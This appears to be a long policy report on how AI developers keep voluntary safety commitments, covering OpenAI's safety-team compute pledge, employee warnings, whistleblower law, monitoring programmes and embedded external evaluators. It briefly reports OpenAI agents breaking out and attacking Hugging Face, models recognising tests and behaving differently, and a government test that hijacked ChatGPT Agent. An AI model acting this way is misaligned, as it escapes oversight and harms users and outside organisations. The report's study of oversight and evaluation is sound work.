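These accounts suggest that OpenAI broke its promise, but the promise's wording makes a breach hard to establish. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chip-years of computing power by July 2023 (a chip-year is one chip running for a year). The team would have been due 20,000 chip-years by July 2027, or about 4,200 in the first ten months at an even rate. If it had received only 500 by then, OpenAI could still have said that it planned to provide most of the computing power later. That defence became much less convincing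 once the team no longer existed.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it would buy later. If the company later secured another million chip-years, the team's 20,000 would be less than 2% of the total.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives, concerned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They did so months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's reprint of the report, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said the company added no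 security measures in response.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company was committed to safety, took all such concerns seriously, and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security, and said OpenAI had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

The reporters saw the messages, which makes the account stronger than one based on memory. But the employees were anonymous, and readers can't tell how many other warnings the executives had received or how many of those were wrong. It's also unclear whether better monitoring would have prevented the breach. The Times disclosed in its report that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

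OpenAI's own investigation supports part of the account. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed warning signs in its models' behaviour weeks before the breach.

Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, who signed the White House accord for OpenAI, and Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. A sponsor with that much influence can remove obstacles quickly. But if that person is also under pressure to release models on time, staff need someone else to turn to when security and the release schedule conflict.

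### When staff press for compliance

Employees can resist a company's promises, but they can also push the company to keep them, partly because they see test results and release plans that outsiders don't. In July 2026, some published a letter about their concerns, titled "Pacing the Frontier". A public letter can show executives that more than one or two people share a concern, and a developer that competes for researchers has reason to pay attention. To establish that a company has broken a particular promise, someone also has to supply the records.

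Employees who want to disclose records need protection. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these terms. The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers to stop using such agreements, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

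California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made some of these protections law. Frontier developers may not retaliate against employees who report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter.

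The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed such a risk might not qualify. An employee who reports only a broken voluntary promise may not qualify either, because breaking such a promise is not in itself illegal.

Designers of a commitment can partly close the second gap. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If signatories wrote a promise about catastrophic risk into their frameworks, an employee who reported that the promise had been broken would be reporting a possible violation of the law.

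### Remedies

#### A named owner

A senior sponsor can settle a dispute, but somebody has to collect the objections and bring them to the sponsor. Massachusetts had this problem when it proposed an addition to its Project XL scheme, under which dry cleaners, photo processors and printers certified their own compliance every year. The EPA replied with a long list of questions. A state official told GAO that apparently nobody at the EPA had the job of combining the comments from its offices. The state shelved the proposal, and work on it resumed only after the policy director of the EPA's enforcement office stepped in.

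The EPA had already tried to prevent such confusion. In April 1999, three months before it sent Massachusetts those questions, it published a manual for its project teams that set out who would decide what and gave the decisions to a council of senior career managers. The manual alone evidently did not ensure that someone was responsible for every proposal. The EPA expected this and other changes to cut negotiations to between six months and a year. The parties to the redevelopment of a steelworks site in Atlanta reached a first agreement in eight months, which is encouraging. But this is only one project, and they signed only days after the EPA published the manual, so other changes probably account for most of the speed.

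#### A budget

State officials told GAO that heavy workloads and limited resources were an obstacle in 11 of the 20 initiatives. Michigan made its work a high priority, moved resources to it and went ahead. Nebraska's environmental agency said that work required by federal law used all its resources, and it had not pursued any major initiative that needed EPA approval. Officials may blame the budget for not pursuing a project they never wanted, so these explanations are only moderate evidence that resources were the obstacle.

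OpenAI's experience shows that the budget also needs a timetable. If OpenAI had promised at least 1,000 chip-years every quarter and published usage figures, those figures would have revealed a shortfall within months. The company could also let the safety team's leader confirm the figures, since that person knows whether the team received the computing power.

#### Authority to delay a release

The employees in the Times report could warn executives, but nothing in the report suggests that they could stop the tests. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to "empower" trust and safety teams but did not specify any power to stop tests. Companies later scored poorly on this promise.

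When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it cited security concerns that its researchers had raised, according to DT Next. This time staff warnings influenced a release, but only after a public failure, and executives still made the decision. It's unclear from the two episodes whether formal authority would have changed the first outcome.

One cautious design would let the head of safety postpone a release for ten working days, with only the board able to end the delay early. A mistaken objection would then delay the release by two weeks at most. The product team would also have a reason to share test results sooner, because a late surprise could make the team miss its release date. The head of safety's pay should not depend on meeting that date.

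#### A protected reporting line

OpenAI says it had internal channels for raising concerns, and employees also wrote to its executives. Neither route would have helped if the people who received the warnings put the deadline first. Warnings should therefore go to someone who has no stake in the release, such as an independent director.

A reporting channel also has to produce an answer. In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a security research non-profit, reported a serious flaw through OpenAI's public reward scheme. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, told the Times that the report languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. A junior employee who reports a problem may not have such contacts.

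SB 53's monthly updates are meant to stop reports from disappearing in this way, but the law is too new for anyone to know whether they do. In the meantime, a board could ask how many warnings staff submitted, how long each waited for a reply, and how many led to a change. If staff submitted none, the board should find out whether they know about the channel and trust it.

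## Monitoring whether companies keep their commitments

A board learns from its staff that the company has broken a commitment only if someone chooses to report it. A government that wants to know whether every signatory is complying needs evidence on a fixed schedule, even when nobody has complained. The 2013 review of older agreements also linked success to credible monitoring with published results.

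### The steps

Take a promise to have outside experts test every major model before release. A government office could monitor it as follows:

1. Record what each company did before it signed. If outsiders tested two of a company's five releases in the previous year, its baseline is 40%. Without that figure, nobody could tell whether a later result of 60% was an improvement.
2. Write the indicators, which are yes-or-no tests that turn part of a commitment into something an outsider can score. "Did outside experts deliver a written report before the release date?" is a usable indicator, but "Did the company test the model thoroughly?" is not. The office should also decide in advance how to score a company that sends no evidence.
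3. Choose who collects the data. Companies have the best records but also a reason to flatter themselves. Outsiders are more independent but may see only what a company publishes. One compromise is for companies to report and for someone else to check a sample.
4. Publish the results for each company. If five companies score 90% and one scores 30%, the average is a respectable 80%, which tells the public nothing about the sixth company.
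5. Repeat the exercise on fixed dates with the same indicators. If an indicator has to change, the office can score one round both ways so that people can still follow the trend.

Two older programmes published each company's results for several years. Performance rose in one until every company met its target, but fell in the other.

### Automatic braking in American cars

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not do enough. In September 2015, ten carmakers promised to fit it to virtually all their new cars for the US market. Ten more joined in March 2016, and the twenty together represented more than 99% of that market. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, brokered the promise with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. Insurers pay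 less when cars crash less, so IIHS had a reason to care whether carmakers kept the promise.

Each carmaker promised that at least 95% of its cars and trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds would have automatic emergency braking by the production year that began on 1 September 2022. In tests at 12 and 25 miles per hour, the system had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 miles per hour in one test or by 5 in both. Each company submitted its figures to a public file every year until it met the target. Consumer Reports, an organisation that tests products, helped with the monitoring and compiled its own data on which models had the system as standard.

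The table covers seven of the 20 companies. The 2017 figures come from NHTSA's first update, and the 2018 figures from NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. The later figures come from two IIHS reports, *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Each production year ends in August.

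| Share of light vehicles with the brakes | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 56% | 90% | 92% | 97% | over 95% | over 95% |
| BMW | 58% | 49% | 84% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Ford | 2% | 6% | 65% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| Maserati (with Alfa Romeo in 2017 and 2018) | 30% | 27% | 69% | 48% | 71% | 96% |
| General Motors | 20% | 24% | 29% | 47% | 73% | 98% |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 96% | 96% |
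| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 99% |

Four companies had met the target by 2019, ten by 2020 and all 20 by 2023. BMW's figure fell in 2018 and Maserati's in 2020, but neither company broke the promise, which set no interim targets. The pressure on slow companies came from publicity. In 2020 IIHS named the five that had equipped fewer than half their vehicles. David Friedman of Consumer Reports singled out Fiat Chrysler and said the laggards had to explain exactly how they would catch up. Fiat Chrysler's figure rose from 14% to 96% in two years. The rise is consistent with publicity working, but the company may have just waited until the deadline was close.

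A monitor has to explain how it scores companies that don't report, as Jaguar Land Rover's case shows. According to Consumer Reports, all of the company's 2021 models came with automatic braking as standard. The company still scored zero because it had not reported that the brakes met the requirements. A reader who saw only the official percentage might have thought that none of its cars had automatic braking.

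A high overall percentage can also hide a gap. In 2023 General Motors had fitted the brakes to only 6% of its trucks between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, yet it exceeded 95% across its whole output. If a company builds a million vehicles and 40,000 are heavy trucks, it can leave the brakes off every heavy truck and still reach 96%. In 2017 NHTSA had described the target for 2025 as virtually all trucks in that weight class, but by 2023 IIHS was describing it as 95% of a company's entire production, which General Motors had already met. An AI developer could similarly test 19 of its 20 releases and leave out the most capable, so a monitor should report the riskiest models separately.

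### The EU code on online hate speech

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct with the European Commission, the EU's executive. They promised to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours and to remove the content if it was illegal. Eight more companies joined later, according to *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (2025).

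The Commission had outside organisations report content to the platforms and record how each platform responded. In the 2021 round, 35 organisations sent 4,543 notices from 22 countries over six weeks, according to eucrim's *6th Evaluation of Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*. All the organisations followed an agreed method so that the Commission could compare rounds. The Commission now describes the exercise as "mystery shopping". Its advantage is that it tests what a platform does when it receives a report, regardless of the platform's published policy.

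| Monitoring round | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| 2025 | 57.7% | 60.6% |

The figures up to 2022 come from the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) and, for removals in 2021, from the Centre for Peace Studies' *Seventh evaluation of the Code of Conduct*. The 2025 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct*.

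The averages combine very different results from individual platforms. In 2022 TikTok reviewed 91.7% of notices within 24 hours, up from 82.5% the year before, while the other platforms became slower. YouTube removed 90.4% of the reported content and Twitter 45.4%, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). The removal rate is harder to interpret than the review rate because a platform may have been right to keep some of the content.

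When performance fell in 2022, the Commission published the decline and named the platforms. The figures had not recovered by the next monitoring round, in November and December 2025. By then the Commission had brought a revised code into the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The platforms as a group were still keeping their main promise in 2025, because they had promised to review only a majority of notices on time. They had exceeded that 50% target by so much in 2020 that they could become far slower and still comply. Those who design a code could prevent this by raising the target as performance improves, or by requiring a company to explain any fall of more than, say, ten percentage points.

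The 2025 figures are less reliable evidence of the trend. Digital Watch's *EU monitoring highlights platform performance under revised hate speech code* reports that platforms disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors. Many of the errors seem to have occurred because monitors used the wrong reporting channel, according to the European Commission's *First results published under revised Code of Conduct*. This problem doesn't affect the fall between 2020 and 2022.

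The two programmes differed partly because the companies had promised different kinds of work. Once a carmaker has designed the brakes into a model, every new car of that model has them. A platform has to pay people to review reports every day, and it can cut that budget at any time. Most AI safety promises are closer to the platforms' because a developer has to test each new model afresh. AI developers should therefore have to keep reporting, even though the carmakers could stop once they had met their target.

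### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

The White House set up no system for monitoring its 2023 commitments. Four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford later scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had published by 31 December 2024 (Wang, Huang et al., 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

#### How they scored the companies

The team used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 indicators, then wrote criteria for each one. To earn the point for "empowering trust and safety teams", for instance, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection earned that point.

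A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed that it met the criteria, and 0 if they did not or if the researchers found no relevant documents. The researchers searched by hand and with Perplexity, an AI search service. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

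Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 363 of 480 cases (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the other 117. The team calls this substantial agreement, but companies passed a little over half of the indicators, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore roughly midway between chance and perfect, which suggests the commitments were hard to interpret even after the team had broken them into small parts.

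Wang and colleagues sometimes required more for full marks than the companies had promised. The companies had committed to set up rewards for people who find flaws in their systems "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". The scoring gave a separate point for each option, so Google, Meta and three others, which chose only one, scored 50%. The average score on this commitment was 34.4%, although half of the 16 companies had done at least one of the two things. Indicators should give full marks to a company that does exactly what it promised.

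#### Results

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
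| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Not members | 10 | 40.7% |

The researchers suspect that the first companies to sign already had practices closer to the commitments than those of later signatories. The first group also had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups of 2023 signatories had more than 15 months.

All six forum members in this sample were among the seven companies that signed in July 2023, so signing early and belonging to the forum overlap almost completely. The seventh company, Inflection, scored 36.7%, much like the companies that signed later. This might suggest that membership matters more than signing early, but Inflection had also lost most of its staff to Microsoft by the time it was scored.

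Membership also earned points directly, because the researchers counted it as evidence that a company shares information with other companies and belongs to a forum that shares information on risks. Without those two indicators, members would average 73% and non-members 42%, which is only a slightly smaller gap, so these points explain little of it. The members also include some of the largest and richest developers, which can afford more testing and more staff to write about it.

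Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2%, but half of them got full marks because they made no such products. The other eight averaged about 84%. No company received the point for helping citizens understand AI.

#### How OpenAI scored 83.3%

OpenAI received 25 of the 30 points.

| Commitment | Points | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking models to find flaws | 3 of 3 | |
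| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | A programme to detect disloyal insiders |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | The model's limitations and its appropriate uses |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | Evidence of empowered trust and safety teams |
| Help with large problems | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand AI |

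Some of the scoring decisions were close. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft launched a $2 million fund to educate voters and vulnerable groups about AI. The scorers withheld the point because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact.

Some of the points OpenAI received are also questionable, so a gap of one or two points between companies means little. OpenAI got both points for rewards because the scorers judged that its scheme covered problems with its models, but Transformer had reported in 2024 that the scheme excluded flaws in models. If Transformer was right, OpenAI would have 23 points, or 76.7%, and Anthropic would have the highest score. OpenAI also got a point for reporting societal risks because it had assessed weapons risks and effects on different occupations. Meta had reported on weapons risks too, but lost the point because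 it had not covered fairness and bias.

#### Which average to use

The paper's average for the protection of model weights is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results section. The difference comes from how they treat Palantir, which sells software built around AI models. The full version's table gives Palantir all three points by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. The companies have 11 of 48 possible points (22.9%) with those three included and 8 of 48 (17%) without them.

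The researchers probably changed how they treated Palantir late in the process and did not update every sentence. The results section still has eleven companies scoring zero and none receiving full marks, which is true only if Palantir has no points. It also lists Palantir's total as 36.7%, while the table gives 46.7%, a difference of three rubric points. The overall average of 53.3% matches the table. In the shorter conference version, Wang and colleagues give that average as 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the text.

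The correct average of the published scores is therefore 22.9%, but this overstates the companies' security because Palantir's points reflect no security practice. Excluding Palantir gives a better figure of 18%, or 8 of a possible 45 points. However the scores are counted, only five companies published evidence of protecting their model weights: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

#### Does the study measure conduct or disclosure?

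A company could protect its model weights very well, publish nothing about it and score zero without breaking any commitment, because seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Secrecy may even be sensible, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help an attacker.

Wang and colleagues accept that companies may comply without publishing the evidence, but argue that it is fair to judge them on what they disclose because they made these promises in public and have said they support transparency. They add that companies could probably reveal more without harming their finances, reputation or security. For each of the three indicators on protecting model weights, at least one company had published evidence, so some disclosure is possible.

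The objection that companies may do more than they publish doesn't apply to the commitment on public reporting, because there the companies promised disclosure itself. They received 64% of the points for that commitment. Only five of the 16 got the point for reporting safety evaluations, which the team awarded only if the tests covered severe risks such as weapons or child safety. Across the other 23 indicators, companies received 50% of the points. Unpublished work could explain the lower score, but those promises may also be harder to keep.

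A published document can also make a company look better than it is. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations. The researchers point out that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues' answer is a good reason to ask companies for more evidence, but a zero still doesn't show that a company broke a promise. A score in this study is best read as the share of promises for which a company had published some evidence. An external auditor could examine confidential records on the others.

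The team recommends that future signatories publish a report, for example six months after signing, on what they have done about each promise and whether the promise led them to change anything. It praised Anthropic for a web page that matched its actions to its commitments. Companies can delete such material, as Anthropic did in 2025, so monitors should save dated copies.

### What wider indices add

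Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so their study cannot show whether any company improved or got worse after 2024. Some organisations assess AI developers repeatedly, but none of them set out to track the White House commitments. SaferAI, for instance, scores the text of safety frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index is useful for spotting changes in companies' policies, such as weakened pledges to pause. It also grades developers such as Alibaba that signed none of the main Western commitments, so readers can compare them with the signatories. But each grade covers a developer's safety practices as a whole, so a company could get a poor grade while keeping every promise, or a good one after breaking a promise that carried little weight in the total. The index's evidence ends almost four months before the White House accord, so it can serve as part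 of a baseline for the accord but not as a test of compliance.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired the scoring method for the White House study, explicitly measures disclosure. According to Wang and colleagues, it scores developers each year on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, its capabilities and risks, and its use in society. A monitor could use the indicators on capabilities and risks to check promises about public reporting. The total score is less helpful, because a company can raise it by publishing more about its data, which the White House commitments did not ask for. The index also can't show whether a company acted on a risk it disclosed.

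## Choosing independent auditors and evaluators

A company can report that its model is dangerous and then do nothing about it. An external auditor or evaluator has to see records and systems that the company does not publish to find out what it did. The value of their work depends heavily on who hires them and what the company lets them see.

### Auditing controls and evaluating models

An audit checks whether a company's controls work, while an evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose a company promises to monitor all its AI agents for signs of hacking. An auditor would ask for a list of every agent the company ran last month, pick some at random, and check whether the monitor covered them and whether anyone responded to its alerts. An evaluator would give the model a chance to hack something in a sealed test network and record what it did.

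A developer needs both an independent auditor and an independent evaluator. If its model is harmless but its monitoring is broken, an evaluation of the model will find nothing wrong, and the next model may be more dangerous.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do serious harm while the company is still using it internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from wider access,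 but the incident supports its argument.

Whoever designs an audit or evaluation has five choices to make. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each.

| Choice | Audit of controls | Evaluation of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the outsider? | A regulator, or a board committee independent of the executives | The same, or a government office that does the tests itself |
| Who pays? | A fund that pays the same fee whatever the result | The same, with the company supplying computing power |
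| What access? | Logs, incident records and private interviews with staff | The model with and without its safeguards, and earlier versions from training |
| Who sees the report? | The board and government in full, and the public in summary | The same, without details that would help an attacker |
| Who can act on it? | Someone who can order the company to repair a control | Someone who can delay or withdraw the model |

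### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on the first two choices comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants needed environmental audits but chose and paid their own auditors. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that tested whether different incentives would make the reports more honest.

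The researchers chose plants at random for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system changed three things:

- **Appointment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
- **Pay.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. In the second year, their pay also depended on their accuracy.
- **Checking.** A separate team went back to some of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.

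Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. The new system made auditors more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution.

Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the new system is a much more likely explanation for these results than differences between the plants. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than most studies of voluntary agreements. But the plants got all three changes together, so the main comparison can't show how much each one contributed. An AI agreement that copied only the fixed fee might achieve much less.

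Two differences make the Gujarat results harder to apply to AI. The auditors there measured pollution against a numerical limit, so another team could repeat a reading to find out who was wrong. Two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer, and no instrument can settle the disagreement. The plants also answered to a state regulator with legal powers, so an honest report could lead to a penalty. An AI evaluator's honest report may not change what a company does if nobody has the power to act on it.

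### Peer review in the nuclear industry

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The industry funds INPO, which relies on experienced operators to judge one another's plants.

INPO periodically visits every plant to evaluate it and the company departments that support it, according to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Between visits, it collects data on equipment, power output and unplanned events. In American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place explains that managers can compare the reactors at one site with each other and their company with the whole industry. If INPO finds a large enough gap in performance, it writes an "area for improvement" for the plant to address.

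Chief executives help enforce the system. Utility executives make up INPO's board, and an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the industry, provides other views. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO rated plants and presented the results to the assembled chief executives in private. An executive whose plant did badly had to face peers who understood the problem and would also suffer if the plant had an accident.

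Insurance gives members another reason to cooperate. Under the Price-Anderson Act, US reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at any one of their plants. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but according to the commentator Jack Devanney, a plant outside it would find insurance nearly impossible to get. Devanney is a fierce critic of the government regulator and considers INPO far more effective.

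That regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), places each reactor in one of five performance categories. It increases oversight of reactors in the third and fourth and requires any in the fifth to shut down. The American Nuclear Society's *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* (2025) reports that no reactor was in the bottom three categories in the assessments issued in March 2025. The NRC also holds a public meeting or other event about each plant's results. Operators can therefore speak frankly to INPO in private while the public still gets an assessment from the NRC.

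It's hard to say how much of the industry's good record is due to INPO. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's trade association, credits INPO, the NRC and the operators' own safety culture. Every plant has had both INPO's peer review and NRC regulation, so there is no group of plants with peer review alone to compare them with.

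AI has only some of these features.

| Feature of the nuclear system | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outsiders work on site | Yes, in pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Staff from rival companies review one another | Only in part: OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 |
| Inspectors use one rating scale for every company | No, although outside groups grade what companies publish |
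| Chief executives see their rivals' inspection results | No known equivalent |
| Insurance depends on accepting inspection | No known equivalent |
| A specialist regulator can order a shutdown | No federal equivalent in the United States |

The 2025 exercise was useful but limited. The companies relaxed some safeguards for the tests and published their findings, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic reported worrying behaviour by two OpenAI models, especially when users tried to misuse them. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well at resisting attempts to bypass their training. But neither company inspected the other's controls, and the models were already public.

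### Testing by governments

Government testers don't depend on a developer for their income, and some have information about weapons and hacking that private evaluators aren't allowed to see. OpenAI was one of the first companies to make voluntary testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI first thought that an attacker couldn't exploit them, but when it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. CAISI had received early access to learn how the system worked, but it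 attacked the released version, so a government agreement should also cover testing after release. OpenAI chose which examples to publish, and this one is little evidence of how it responds to less welcome findings.

The voluntary programme that President Trump ordered in June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model before trusted partners receive it. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the programme covers, and the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that offered two days would still fit Taft's description, and two days may be too short to find a flaw like the ones in ChatGPT Agent. The programme's unpublished framework might set a minimum.

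The order requires protections for confidential information and intellectual property, and safeguards against insiders who might leak them, according to NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). These protections should make developers more willing to take part. But when tests are classified, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed or whether officials raised an objection.

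Officials who find a serious danger can try to persuade the developer to wait, but the order gives them no power to license models. That same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for an agency that could block or withdraw unacceptably dangerous models, according to The Decoder. He compared this to the inspections aircraft have to pass.

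### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei proposed a step companies could take without a law. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. An embedded evaluator can both audit and evaluate, because they can watch a model in training and see how staff respond when something goes wrong.

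#### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI also promised editorial independence. But two unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it only wanted to remove confidential information, not approve the full text of reports.

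More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter with minimum conditions for independent evaluation. They wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation.

#### Anthropic's arrangements

In mid-October Anthropic announced terms with METR that met many of these demands. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants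 six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

- At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms.
- At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.
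- At the highest level, they have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship with the company. This is a reasonable argument for limiting access at first, but a weaker one for controlling publication. A new evaluator might make mistakes, but Anthropic could correct them by publishing a reply alongside the report. An evaluator that hopes to move up a level also has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, which makes that decision.

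#### OpenAI's arrangements

OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November. The four organisations taking part will examine different things, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

- Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training. It will publish findings, but its work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers.
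- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether trained models behave as intended.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI. The Apollo terms come from Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from those the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

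| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Staff encouraged to share information | Free discussion only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
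| Explaining the limits | METR can dispute redactions in public | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. Suppose an engineer says that the company switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find logs that show it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer said.

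OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

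OpenAI's pilot does not meet the wording of Altman's promise, because an employee doesn't need permission to talk to most colleagues. The pilot still gives outsiders much more to test than a finished model. Apollo also has the right to describe the pilot's limits, which will let readers judge how far to trust its two planned reports.

### Security, trade secrets and independence

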